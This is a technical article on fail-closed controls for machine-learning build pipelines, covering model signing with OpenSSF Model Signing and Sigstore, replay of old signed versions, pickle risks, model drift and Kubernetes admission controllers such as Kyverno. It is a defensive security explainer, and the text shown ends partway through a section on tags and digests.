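# Fail-closed controls in machine-learning build pipelines: signatures, provenance checks and the refusal of drifted models

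## What it means for a model pipeline to fail closed

A machine-learning build pipeline is the chain of software that collects training data, trains a model on it, packages the result and delivers it to the servers that answer users' requests. An artifact is any file or set of files that the pipeline produces or uses. Examples include model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), tokenizers (which split text into the units a model reads), software packages and container images (programs bundled with the libraries they need). At certain points in the pipeline, called gates, software either admits an artifact to the next stage or refuses it. A gate fails closed if it refuses the artifact whenever a check fails, cannot run or lacks the evidence it needs. It fails open if it admits the artifact when a check cannot run or lacks evidence.

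The distinction comes from general computer security, but it matters more for models because nobody can judge a model by reading it. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, a preprint from the KTH Royal Institute of Technology, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) contrast trained weights with training scripts and container images, whose behaviour an engineer can work out from their contents. Whoever deploys a model therefore relies largely on tests and on records about the file, and has to decide in advance what to do when a record is missing.

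### One model, from data to serving

Suppose an insurer takes an open-weight language model and fine-tunes it (trains it further on its own examples) to sort incoming claims.

The training data can change before training starts. A supplier may clean its data differently, or a migration of an internal system may change what a field means. Cesarano and Monperrus note that such a change enters the dataset unnoticed unless the pipeline records the state of the source when it collects the data. A new retry policy in the collection software can also alter which examples arrive, even when the sources and the training code stay the same.

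Training adds two places where someone could tamper with the model. Somebody could substitute a different file for the base model, which the insurer downloads from a public hub, and an intruder who controls the training machines can alter the weights during training.

The insurer then packages the model. It may convert the weights to another file format or quantize them, which means storing the numbers at lower precision to save memory. The quantized model usually keeps its old name even though its arithmetic has changed. If the insurer trained only an adapter, a small add-on to the base model, it works properly only with the exact base it was trained against.

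The finished model then goes to a registry, a server that stores versions for others to fetch. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), warns that a malicious or compromised insider could tamper with a model after training but before publication. Attackers target storage in ordinary software too. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an industry specification, cites the Codecov attack, in which an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the storage bucket from which users downloaded directly.

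At deployment, settings determine which version receives requests, so one edited line can replace the approved model with an old one. At serving, a new graphics driver or inference engine can change the numerical results from the same weights, and an edited prompt or output filter can have a much larger effect on what users see. Hardly anyone could track all of this by hand. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects and found that it pulled in 11,508 packages.

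### Digest, signature, attestation and provenance

When training ends, the insurer has a file of weights, A. A cryptographic hash function H computes a short value from its bytes, the digest:

d = H(A)

With SHA-256, a common choice, the digest is 64 hexadecimal characters long whatever the size of the file, and any change to the file changes it. When a file A′ reaches the gate, the verifier (the software that carries out the check) computes d′ = H(A′). If d′ ≠ d, the bytes are not the ones that left training. Dhekne (2026) notes in *Modelstamp*, a preprint by an independent researcher, that an attacker who replaces both the file and an unprotected record of its digest leaves a pair that still matches. Comparing digests therefore shows whether the file matches the record, but not who made the record.

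The insurer needs a signature for that. Its training service signs d with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that the key's holder vouched for that digest. SLSA's *Software attestations* likens a bare signature to a single bit of metadata, whose meaning the signer and the verifier must agree on separately. The signature might identify who produced the file, or it might mean that the file is fit for some purpose.

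An attestation is a signed statement with a subject, which identifies the artifact by its digest, and a predicate, which holds the claim. The insurer's evaluation service might sign the statement "the model with digest d sorted 94% of the test claims correctly". An attestation can also carry provenance, the record of how an artifact was made, such as "the model with digest d came from dataset snapshot 31, base model B and training code version C, on cluster T". The digest is used to check whether the bytes are the same, and the signature to check who vouches for them.

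These checks depend on whether the signer can be trusted. CoSAI recommends that the consumer first decide whether to trust the identity behind a claim, then validate the signature, and only then rely on the contents. If the claim turns out to be false, the consumer can trust that identity less in future. CoSAI also recommends a single signature over the digests of all the model's files, in the OpenSSF signature format, so that consumers don't have to fetch and check a separate signature for each file.

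Provenance is weaker for models than for ordinary software. A second party can repeat a reproducible software build and compare digests. Training does not repeat exactly, because GPU scheduling and floating-point rounding introduce small differences that compound over millions of steps. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that an attacker who compromises a legitimate training cluster can produce a backdoored model with valid attestations, and that retraining on clean machines would not reveal the tampering, since the digests would differ anyway. They propose recomputing the steps that do repeat exactly, such as preprocessing and quantization, and trusting the attester only for the training step. This seems right to me but limited, because the training step is also where a backdoor would be most useful to an attacker.

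### Four results and two designs

A check on an artifact can end in four ways, and a gate needs a decision for each. The table uses the insurer's signature check as the example.

| Result of the check | Example | Gate that fails closed | Gate that fails open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | The signature is valid and comes from the training service | Admit | Admit |
| Fail | The signature does not match the file | Refuse | Refuse |
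| Could not run | The verifier crashes or does not respond | Refuse | Admit |
| Evidence missing | The model arrives without a signature | Refuse | Admit |

Fail-closed and fail-open gates both admit a model that passes a check and refuse one that fails it. They differ only when the check could not run or the evidence is missing. With several checks, a fail-closed gate admits a model only if every required check passed, while a fail-open gate admits it unless some check failed. An engineer who tests a gate with one good model and one tampered model will therefore see the same behaviour from either design.

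An attacker can bypass a gate that fails open without forging a signature, by deleting the signature or overloading the verifier until it stops responding.

MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines failing open as a design that responds to an error by falling back to a state less secure than other available options. MITRE traces it to a wish to "fail functional", which means keeping things working to save on administration and support. A pipeline can fail open because a single error handler logs a timeout and lets the release continue. According to a security requirement on STIG Viewer (2023), a failure should follow the same execution path as a refusal, so a function such as validate() should return false when an exception occurs. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the US government's general catalogue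 of controls, contains the same principle. Its guidance, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Secure Failure And Recovery*, is that components should "fail in a state that denies rather than grants access".

### Why the check comes before loading

Some model files can run code the moment a program opens them. The best-known case is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions that a small virtual machine inside Python executes to rebuild the saved object. Some of those instructions import a function by name and call it with arguments from the file. Legitimate models use this to reconstruct complicated parts, but an attacker can use it to call almost any function on the victim's machine, as Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PickleBall*. A revision of Python's documentation, *Warn more strongly and clearly about pickle security*, put a warning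 about the danger in bold type. Formats such as Safetensors and GGUF avoid the problem by restricting a file to data in a fixed layout.

A check that runs after a model file is loaded is too late, because the file's code may already have stolen credentials or interfered with the check. The verifier has to treat the file as plain bytes, compute its digest and validate the signature before letting the loader open it. CoSAI advises verifying the file right after download and ideally again just before it is loaded into memory, which leaves less time for someone to swap it between the check and the load. A valid signature on a pickle file identifies who vouched for the code that will run, but doesn't make that code harmless. CoSAI therefore mentions that a deployment policy may ban all pickle files, including signed ones.

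Pickle remains common enough for this to matter. Kellas and colleagues found pickle models in 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. *DITTO*, a preprint by Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), found them in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories. The difference suggests that newer projects use pickle less, but it doesn't measure a decline, because *DITTO* counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, while the earlier survey included older ones.

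The preprint also gives a real example of missing evidence. Hugging Face scans pickle files and publishes the results, but of the 10,125 files that Qin and colleagues suspected of using pickle, 1,266 had no valid scan result, and inspection showed that 685 of those did use pickle. A gate that relied on the published scans and failed open would have admitted all 685. Another 2,998 files were labelled "caution", which is neither a pass nor a fail, so an operator has to decide beforehand how the gate should treat that label. Refusing all of these files would block many harmless models if the scanner's warnings are often wrong. They may well be, since PickleScan, the tool that Hugging Face uses, flagged 177 of 706 harmless models in the same study.

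### Three kinds of drift

A model can pass every check on its bytes and still run differently from the one the insurer approved. Three kinds of difference need separate names because a gate needs different evidence to detect each.

Environment drift is a difference between the software recorded when a model is saved and the software present when it is loaded. If the insurer saves its model under one version of a numerical library and later rebuilds the server image with a newer version, the digest still matches. According to Dhekne, a version difference is evidence that the recorded state has changed, but the model may behave exactly as before. Detecting the drift requires a list of versions made when the model was saved.

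Configuration drift is a difference between a system's approved settings and the settings it is running with. Suppose the insurer approved version 7 for all claims, but an engineer edits the routing rule during an incident so that a tenth of them go to version 6. Both files are intact and their signatures are valid, so only a comparison with the approved settings would reveal the edit.

Behavioural drift is a measured change in a model's outputs, whatever the cause. Cesarano and Monperrus cite an older, much-quoted result in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% over three months. Users had no earlier version to return to and no public list of changes. Even when a company controls the whole system, finding the cause can be hard. In a scenario from their preprint, a team re-indexes its document store, tightens an output filter and edits the system prompt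 within two weeks, and the answers get worse while the speed and error dashboards look normal. To detect this drift, the team needs baseline outputs or scores from the approved system on a fixed set of inputs. Without a baseline, the check ends in "evidence missing" and a fail-closed gate refuses the release.

### The price of refusing

If the verifier goes down, releases stop, including urgent ones such as a replacement for a faulty model in production. Each service the gate depends on makes a stoppage more likely. Suppose the gate needs the registry, the verifier and a store of attestations, and each is available 99.9% of the time and fails independently of the others. All three are then available about 99.7% of the time, which leaves roughly 26 hours a year in which nothing can ship. A gate that fails open would let releases through during those hours, with at least one check not done.

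SLSA prioritizes integrity over availability. It lists network errors and service outages among the threats to a supply chain but does not directly address them. Under the NIST guidance, a system that detects a failed security function may shut down completely, but it may also route around the failed component or roll back to a secure state, provided it keeps enforcing its policy throughout. For the insurer, this could mean using a second verifier and keeping an approved older model in service while new releases wait. In Kubernetes, which many companies use to run containers, the choice between refusing and admitting during an outage is a setting.

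Strict rules also block good models, even when everything is working. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default used a restricted loader that permits only a short list of functions in a pickle file. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models and found that 219 of them (15.4%) contained at least one model that the loader would reject. Some library maintainers responded by switching off the restriction in their own code. Flair, a text-processing library, does this to load its models, one of which has been downloaded more than a million times. Its users have to rely on scanners and their own judgement instead.

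## OpenSSF Model Signing: what a signature on a model covers

A deployable model is usually a directory of files. The insurer's claims model might consist of weights, a tokenizer and a configuration file, and replacing any one of them can change how it sorts claims. If the insurer signs each file separately, someone can combine the weights of version 7 with the tokenizer of version 6, and every signature will still be valid. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives this as one reason older signing methods suit models badly. Signing the whole directory as a single block prevents this, but then a one-line edit to the configuration requires hashing many gigabytes again.

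OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) hashes each file separately and signs the list of digests. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, developed it with Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the software in April 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the file format as a standard in June. The reference software is a Python package from Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software. Its October release, *model-signing 1.1.1* (Sigstore, 2025), has one command for signing and one for verifying.

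### From three files to one bundle

Suppose version 7 of the claims model has three files: weights.safetensors, tokenizer.json and config.json. The insurer signs it as follows.

1. The tool computes a digest for each file, normally with SHA-256. Call these d₁, d₂ and d₃.
2. It writes a manifest, which lists each file's path beside its digest, and computes a single root digest r from the list.
3. It puts the manifest into an in-toto statement. In-toto is an open format for attestations, with the subject and predicate described earlier. The subject is the model, identified by r. The predicate holds the list of files and the settings used for hashing.
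4. It signs the statement and wraps statement and signature together in an envelope, so that neither travels without the other.
5. It adds the material that a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a certificate, and saves everything as a Sigstore bundle. This is a small JSON file, by default called model.sig, and the model's own files stay as they were.

The verifier checks the signature and the signer, then hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the expected digests in the statement.

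The documentation is inconsistent about the third step. The notes for version 1.1.1 still describe the subjects as a list of paths and digests, which seems to be an older layout. But in *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, a discussion on the project's GitHub page, ralphbean gives the root digest as the subject. *Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool*, a tutorial by hsiangjenli, matches this account. It describes a verifier that reads the hashing settings from the predicate, recomputes the digests, compares the list and then checks the overall digest. A team that writes its own parser should test it on a bundle from the version it uses.

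Old bundles are still in circulation. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, some production systems had adopted signatures from version 0.2, before the format was stable. Version 1.0.1 made them verifiable again by reproducing the old behaviour "bug for bug". An operator therefore has to decide whether to accept these bundles at the gate or ask the publisher to sign again.

### Key pairs, certificates and keyless signing

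OMS uses the same manifest for every kind of signing key. What the bundle contains and what the verifier has to supply depend on the kind of key.

| Option | Material in the bundle | What the verifier supplies | Who else could sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key pair | An identifier for the public key, or in older bundles the key itself | The expected public key | Anyone who copies the private key |
| Certificate | The chain of certificates | A root certificate it trusts | Anyone who copies the key, or who obtains a certificate under the same root |
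| Keyless | A short-lived certificate and an entry from a transparency log | The expected identity and login provider | Anyone who takes over the login or workflow |

A key pair is the simplest choice, and the insurer can keep the private key in a hardware device that never releases it. Certificates suit a company that already issues them to its staff and services. Both methods require the company to guard a private key for a long time. CoSAI warns that a leaked key lets attackers sign malicious artifacts. It cites the SolarWinds attack, which is a poor example because those attackers altered the build before the company's own process signed it, so better key protection would not have helped.

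With keyless signing, the insurer's release workflow gets a token from a login provider such as GitHub. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate that ties a new key to the workflow's identity. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that this certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then records the signature and certificate in Rekor, its public transparency log. The bundle includes the certificate and proof that the log contains the entry, so a consumer can verify the model long after the certificate expires.

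Keyless signing removes the long-lived key, but an intruder who takes over the workflow can still sign. The log makes the extra signature visible but doesn't prevent it, and someone has to check the log to notice it. Sigstore advises signers to watch the log for their own identity, and was still developing a monitor for this when it released version 1.1.1. Keyless signing also requires the login provider, the certificate authority and the log to be available during signing, while a company that keeps a key in its own device needs none of them. Companies that want to keep their signing records internal can run a private Sigstore instance.

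### Four models at the gate

The insurer signs version 7 from its release workflow and configures the gate to accept only that workflow's identity. Four versions of the directory then arrive at the gate.

| What arrives | Signature and signer | Files against the signed list | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three files, unchanged | Valid, expected workflow | All match | Admit |
| One byte of the weights altered | Valid, expected workflow | New digest differs from d₁ | Refuse |
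| A fourth file added | Valid, expected workflow | Three match, one is not on the list | Refuse |
| Altered weights, signed again by an intruder | Valid, but from the intruder's account | All would match | Refuse |

If one byte of the weights changes, the signature stays valid because the signed statement is intact, so the gate detects the change only when it hashes the weights. The intruder could put the new digest into the statement, but the insurer's signature would then fail to verify. The remaining option is to sign the edited statement from another account, which anyone with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft login can do through Sigstore. The resulting bundle is cryptographically valid and matches all the files, but it names the wrong signer.

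For this reason the verifier has to name the signer it expects. Sigstore's Python library has a default method for signing but none for verifying, because its developers found no sensible default. The command-line tool defaults to keyless verification, but the user still has to supply the signer's identity. The verifier must also name the login provider, because an account name means little unless the verifier knows which provider checked it. In hsiangjenli's tutorial, a model signed through GitHub fails verification if the user names Google. A workflow's identity can be narrower than a person's. For GitHub Actions, it contains the repository, the workflow file and the branch. The insurer can therefore accept models signed by its release workflow on the main branch and refuse a model that an engineer signed from a laptop.

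Red Hat ran a similar check on a real model, IBM's granite-3.2-2b-instruct. The signed copy passed, but after config.json was deleted, the tool refused it with the error "Signature mismatch". An engineer who saw that message could go looking for a bad key when the fault was a missing file. Version 1.1.0 of the tool added the cause to the error.

The verifier itself can have bugs. Version 1.0.1 fixed one in the command-line tool. After a failed verification, the tool also reported that verification had passed and returned the exit code for success. Automated pipelines usually decide by exit code, so a gate built on the faulty version would have admitted the altered weights, the extra file and the intruder's model. Operators who submitted only good models would not have noticed the bug.

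### Ignored paths and unsigned files

By default, the software leaves Git's own files out of the signature, since they change with every download and are not part of the model. A signer can also exclude other paths. Since version 1.1.0, the bundle records which files the signer left out, and the verifier can skip them automatically. This lets the signer decide what the verifier doesn't check. A safer gate would refuse any model with recorded exclusions that are not on the gate's own short list.

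By default, the tool rejects a directory that contains a file added after signing, as in the example. The option --ignore_unsigned_files makes it skip files that are not on the signed list. An operator might turn this on because a download tool leaves a log file in the directory. If an intruder then adds a pickle copy of the weights, the three signed files still pass, and a loader that uses the pickle instead of the signed weights would run unsigned code. The operator can avoid this by copying only the files on the signed list into an empty directory and loading the model from there.

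Attestations cause the same problem. If the insurer signs the model and later adds a provenance file to the directory, the check fails because the model's signature doesn't cover the new file. A draft change by ralphbean, *Add configurable exclusion of attestation files from model signatures*, would by default exclude files with certain names, including any that end in .sig, from signatures. Each of these files carries its own signature, so excluding them loses little protection as long as no loader reads them as part of the model.

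Some consumers want only part of a model. For example, a hub may offer the same weights as both Safetensors and pickle. CoSAI notes that separate digests let consumers verify only the files they use. Red Hat's deletion test suggests that the tool requires all the signed files by default, so verifying a partial download means explicitly excluding the missing files.

### Who signs, and who verifies

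NVIDIA is the largest user to have described its practice in detail. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and claims that this made NGC the first major model hub to offer signatures. Each signed model's page shows a "Signed" badge. Users can download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, and verify the files with the OpenSSF tool.

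NVIDIA signs its models just before publication, so the signature can't reveal changes made between training and packaging. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible and adding another attestation at publication. NVIDIA's instructions also fetch the certificate from the same service as the model. If an intruder on that service replaced the model, signature and certificate, a pipeline that downloads all three for each release would accept the replacement. The insurer should obtain the certificate once, check it by another route and keep its own copy. It will probably also have to correct the command in the instructions, which omits the word that selects certificate verification in version 1.1.1. Without that word, the command defaults to keyless verification.

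IBM publishes a verification command for its Granite models. The command specifies the account Granite.Preview as the expected signer and IBM's own login service as the identity provider. It skips .git and .gitattributes, and IBM asks users to check first that they have not added, removed or modified any files. IBM still describes the feature as experimental and warns of breaking changes, so a pipeline that uses it should pin the tool's version. HiddenLayer, which co-developed the signing format and so has an interest in its adoption, says Google's Kaggle is adopting it too.

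It is unconfirmed whether Hugging Face signs models or verifies signatures. When version 1.0 launched, Sigstore mentioned Hugging Face only as a hub that could integrate the software, and Red Hat said it hoped for such an integration. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that NVIDIA had confirmed it was buying Hugging Face. NVIDIA may well extend its NGC practice to Hugging Face, but existing models won't become signed just because of the purchase. For now, a team that downloads from Hugging Face should assume it has to verify models itself.

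Publishers' signatures stop altered models only if users verify them. Neither NVIDIA nor IBM gives a figure for how many of its users verify what they download. A badge on a web page shows that a signature exists, but not that anyone has compared it with the copy on the insurer's server. OpenSSF recommends checking a signature when someone uploads the model to a hub, selects it for deployment or uses it as the input for another model. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on that can automate the deployment check for companies that run their models in Kubernetes.

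### The time it takes to hash a large model

Checking a signature takes very little time because the signed statement is small, but hashing the weights takes much longer. Dhekne measured verification time for Modelstamp, which computes a SHA-256 digest of a saved model before loading it. The median rose from 0.032 seconds for a 10 MiB file to 3.334 seconds for a 1 GiB file, a steady rate of roughly 310 MiB per second.

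A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB, or about 133,500 MiB. At Modelstamp's rate, verification would take

133,500 ÷ 310 ≈ 431 seconds,

which is a little over seven minutes. Models of this size are common enough. A Llama 3.1 model that NVIDIA shows with its "Signed" badge is 131 GB. Someone who follows CoSAI's advice to verify after download and again just before loading would spend about 14 minutes on hashing. The second check delays every restart, including the start of extra servers when demand rises, so operators will be tempted to skip it.

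Dhekne's benchmark stopped at 1 GiB and ran on one machine, so the estimate for 140 GB is an extrapolation. The OpenSSF software can also split large files into pieces and hash them in parallel on several processor cores. With a perfect speedup, eight cores would cut the seven minutes to about 54 seconds, if the disk could supply 2.6 GB per second. Many disks are slower than that, and a network drive is likely to be slower still.

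*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) moves the hashing to the graphics processor (GPU), where the model has to be loaded anyway. An ordinary hash function works through a file in sequence, because each step needs the result of the one before. Sentry instead divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes them in parallel. It then combines the results in a Merkle tree, repeatedly hashing them in pairs until one digest remains.

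The largest model in the Sentry tests was GPT2-XL (1.6 billion parameters, 8.6 GB). Hashing it on a CPU took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function, or about 330 MB per second, which is close to Modelstamp's rate. On an RTX A6000 workstation card, Sentry was up to 269 times faster with SHA-3. If the 26 seconds also refer to SHA-3, Sentry would hash the model in about a tenth of a second. The speedup with SHA-256 was much smaller, at most 30 times on the same card and 52.4 times on an A100 data-centre card, because modern CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256.

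These speeds make it practical to check the weights every time a server loads them. But Sentry hashes the weights in GPU memory, not the files on disk, so its digest cannot be compared with those in an OMS manifest. It also doesn't cover the tokenizer or the configuration. The check happens after the program has opened the file, which is harmless for Safetensors, but a malicious pickle would already have run its code. Sentry currently supports only NVIDIA GPUs. The insurer could sensibly run a full OMS check when a model first arrives and a Sentry check at each restart.

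### What a valid signature does not show

Google (2025) lists several ways to tamper with a model, from slight changes to the weights to backdoors that respond only to particular inputs, and argues that signing could prevent most of them. Signing protects only against changes made after the model is signed, so weights altered during training would still pass verification. An intruder who controls the release process can also publish a malicious artifact under the owner's name, as happened with the Python packages Ultralytics and LiteLLM.

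A model can also be bad without any intruder, and CoSAI states that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A signature covers only one exact set of files. Once the insurer fine-tunes or quantizes a signed base model, the publisher's signature no longer matches the result. The insurer therefore has to verify the base model when it arrives and add its own signature to the new model.

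### Old versions with good signatures

Suppose the insurer discovers that version 6 approves one kind of fraudulent claim, and replaces it with version 7. An intruder who can write to the registry then overwrites version 7 with the files of version 6 and their original bundle. The intruder does not need to forge anything, because every digest matches and the signature is valid and comes from the right workflow. The gate therefore admits the model that the insurer withdrew.

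This is a replay, and it defeats any check that covers only the files and the signer. Dhekne included a replay among Modelstamp's eight security tests, and the old evidence passed, as she had expected. CoSAI claims that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious hub altering a model. This is true for consumers who verify the signature, but the hub can still serve an old version or withhold a new one.

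To prevent a replay, the gate needs a record of which version is current. The simplest remedy is to write the root digest of version 7 into the deployment settings and have a colleague review the change. Version 6 has a different root digest, so the gate refuses it. A command in securesign's *Model Transparency*, a modified copy of Sigstore's software, prints a model's digest and could supply the value. Every release then needs a change to the settings, and anyone who can edit them can still bring back version 6.

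The insurer could instead put a version number into a signed attestation and have the gate store the highest number it has accepted. A gate that had already accepted version 7 would then reject version 6. OMS has no settled field for this yet, because Maruseac and colleagues left support for custom annotations to a later release. A newly installed gate has no stored number, so it needs a starting number from a trusted source. If the insurer wants to return to version 6, for instance because version 7 turns out worse, it has to reissue the old files as number 8.

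Neither remedy helps a consumer who wants to follow someone else's latest release and doesn't know that a newer one exists. Every day, the publisher can sign a short statement that names the current root digest and expires the next day. If a hub withholds the new statement, the old one expires and the gate refuses the model. The Update Framework, an established system for distributing software updates, uses such expiring statements, and securesign's version of the software relies on it to deliver Sigstore's keys. This requires another service that has to stay up. If the publisher cannot sign for more than a day, nobody who enforces the rule can deploy its models. For a company that deploys only its own models, like the insurer, fixing the digest in reviewed settings is probably enough.

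## Kubernetes admission control: refusing a model at deployment

The insurer now has a signed model and a reviewed setting that fixes its digest, but neither prevents someone from starting a different model on its servers. A Kubernetes admission controller can prevent this. Every change to a Kubernetes cluster goes through one service, the API server. According to the Kubernetes documentation, an admission controller intercepts a request after the API server has checked the sender's identity and permissions, but before it stores the new object. The controller can therefore refuse a request because of what it contains, even if the engineer who sent it has permission to deploy.

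### One request, from the pipeline to the node

Suppose the insurer's pipeline sends the cluster a request to start an image called claims-server:7. The cluster uses Kyverno, an open-source policy engine, as an admission controller.

1. The pipeline sends the API server a description of a pod, which is a group of one or more containers that Kubernetes starts together. The description identifies the image by its tag, "7".
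2. The API server checks who sent the request and whether the sender may create pods.
3. The API server passes the description to Kyverno in an HTTP call known as a webhook. As Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* explains, mutating webhooks, which can change a request, run before validating ones, which can only accept or reject it.
4. During the mutating call, Kyverno looks up the tag in the registry, checks the image's signature and writes the image's digest into the description.
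5. During the validating call, Kyverno confirms that the image carries a mark showing it was verified, and that the description contains a digest.
6. The API server stores the pod. A node, one of the cluster's machines, downloads the image with that digest and starts it.

According to Kyverno's *Verify Images*, Kyverno checks signatures after applying any other rules that change the request. If one of those rules replaces the registry's address, Kyverno checks the image at the new address.

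The policy below would enforce this for the insurer. It follows the format in Kyverno's *ImageValidatingPolicy*.

```yaml
apiVersion: policies.kyverno.io/v1
kind: ImageValidatingPolicy
metadata:
  name: signed-claims-server
spec:
  validationActions: [Deny]
  webhookConfiguration:
    failurePolicy: Fail
    timeoutSeconds: 15
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
      - resources: [pods]
        operations: [CREATE, UPDATE]
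        apiGroups: ['']
        apiVersions: [v1]
  matchImageReferences:
    - glob: 'registry.insurer.example/*'
  validationConfigurations:
    mutateDigest: true
    verifyDigest: true
    required: true
  attestors:
    - name: release
      cosign:
        key:
          data: |
            (the release service's public key)
  validations:
    - expression: >-
        images.containers.map(c,
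          verifyImageSignatures(c, [attestors.release])).all(n, n > 0)
      message: every image needs a signature from the release key
```

The expression near the end counts the valid signatures on each container image and requires at least one. With keyless signing, a login provider and a workflow identity would replace the public key. Similar functions check an attestation's signature and read its contents, so a policy could also require a recent vulnerability scan.

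Sigstore's own admission controller, policy-controller, splits the same information into image patterns and "authorities", the keys or identities it trusts. According to Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller*, an image must satisfy every policy that matches it, but within one policy a single authority is enough. If the insurer lists its release workflow and its security team as two authorities in the same policy, either signature will admit the image. To require both, the insurer can write a separate policy for each authority.

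### Settings that admit an unchecked image

When a call to the controller doesn't complete, the webhook's failure policy determines whether the API server rejects the request (Fail) or admits it as if the webhook did not exist (Ignore). The *Kyverno End User Threat Model and Hardening Guide* (2026), by the security consultancy ControlPlane and CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, rates Ignore as a high-severity threat. With Ignore on an image policy, the pod is also admitted if Kyverno is running but can't reach the registry that holds the signatures.

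Operators can easily get this setting wrong by copying an example. CNCF's *Announcing Kyverno Release 1.14* (2025) offers a sample policy for strict supply-chain requirements that denies images which fail verification, but sets the failure policy to Ignore. Kyverno's startup option --forceFailurePolicyIgnore also applies Ignore everywhere, and --autoUpdateWebhooks=false makes it the default for the webhooks that Kyverno creates. ControlPlane and CNCF warn that writing Fail into an individual policy doesn't protect against either option, so operators need to inspect the webhook configuration in the running cluster.

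The timeout sets how long a controller can take to respond before the failure policy applies. Kubernetes' *Extensible Admission Controllers* gives a default of 10 seconds. Gatekeeper, another widely used policy engine, allows only 3. In Big Bang's *validatingWebhookTimeoutSeconds might be set too low for larger workloads*, users of a US Defense Department software platform reported that this limit broke perhaps 30% of their application installs, and they raised it to 15 seconds. These failures were visible, but under Ignore the same slow responses would have admitted the applications unchecked, and probably nobody would have reported a problem.

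The timeout also rules out hashing a large model during admission. Kyverno allows at most 30 seconds, according to its *Resource Definitions*. At the rate Dhekne measured for Modelstamp, that is enough time to hash less than 10 GB. An admission controller can only check a signature on a digest, and another program has to hash the weights.

In audit mode, a controller records violations but still admits the workload. This is the default for Kyverno's ClusterPolicy, and most of Kyverno's sample policies also use it to avoid disrupting new users. ControlPlane and CNCF warn that companies can mistake the resulting reports for enforcement. Switching to enforce mode doesn't stop pods already running. Kyverno also permits updates to existing workloads that already violate the new rule, unless the operator sets allowExistingViolations to false. Before switching, the insurer can run "kyverno apply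 --cluster" to see which current workloads the policy would refuse.

One example in Kyverno's documentation combines audit mode with a failure policy of Fail. This is awkward for a production gate, because Kyverno admits unsigned images, but a Kyverno outage stops every deployment the policy covers.

A cluster is divided into namespaces, which usually belong to different teams or applications, and admission controllers skip some of them. Kyverno exempts its own namespace because, with the failure policy set to Fail, an outage could otherwise block its replacement pods and keep it from recovering. Anyone who can create pods in that namespace can bypass Kyverno's policies, so ControlPlane and CNCF recommend restricting write access to it and applying Kubernetes' built-in pod restrictions there. Sigstore's policy-controller checks only namespaces that carry an opt-in label, so a new namespace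 without the label has no signature check.

The controllers also differ when no policy matches an image. Kyverno admits the image, so a policy covering only the insurer's own registry does not block images from Docker Hub. Policy-controller rejects it in any namespace that has opted in. In a tutorial by Chainguard, a company that sells hardened container images, an attempt to start a pod before any policy exists is refused. VMware notes that the pattern "*" in a policy-controller policy matches only Docker Hub's official library, and that matching all images requires "**". An operator who confuses the two will notice under policy-controller's default, because unmatched images are refused, whereas Kyverno would admit images missed through a similar gap.

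| Default behaviour | Kyverno | Gatekeeper | policy-controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| The webhook does not answer | Refuse | Admit | Depends on the installed webhook |
| Time allowed for an answer | 10 seconds | 3 seconds | Depends on the installed webhook |
| A workload violates a policy | Admit and record (ClusterPolicy) | Refuse | Refuse |
| No policy matches | Admit | Admit | Refuse |
| Namespaces not checked | Kyverno's own | Those with an exemption label | Those without an opt-in label |

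Kyverno's *Policy Settings* for version 1.6, published in 2022, says that Kyverno refuses requests during an outage. The 2026 hardening guide is consistent with this, since it treats Ignore as the result of particular options. Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed* says that Gatekeeper admits requests when its webhook is down and relies on later audits to find the invalid ones. Chainguard's *gatekeeper* lists the same failure policy and timeout in its installation settings.

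Google's Policy Controller, which builds on Gatekeeper, exempts only the gatekeeper-system namespace by default, according to Google Cloud's *Exclude namespaces from Policy Controller*. If an operator later withdraws another namespace's exemption, the label that created it stays on the namespace until someone removes it by hand. These defaults do not apply to Binary Authorization, a separate Google service with its own settings.

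Even a strict configuration has a weakness, because the policies are objects in the cluster. They have no effect until someone creates them, and anyone with the right permissions can delete them. Kyverno cannot protect its own webhook configuration, because Kubernetes doesn't send changes to webhook configurations through webhooks. Kubernetes 1.36 introduced an alpha feature that reads policies from files on disk when the API server starts (Kubernetes, 2026). These policies can also protect policies stored in the cluster from modification (Kubernetes, *Manifest-Based Admission Control*).

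Many companies keep admission policies and images in the same registry. ControlPlane and CNCF point out that one compromised pipeline account could then upload a malicious image and weaken the policy that would have refused it. The insurer should sign its policies and use separate accounts for policies and images.

### Tags and digests

A tag is a label that anyone with write access to the registry can usually move to another image. Suppose the insurer's controller verifies claims-server:7 at 10:00, when the tag points to the signed image. At 10:01 an intruder uploads a different image under the same tag. At 10:02 the node pulls claims-server:7 from the registry and gets the intruder's image, which the controller never verified.

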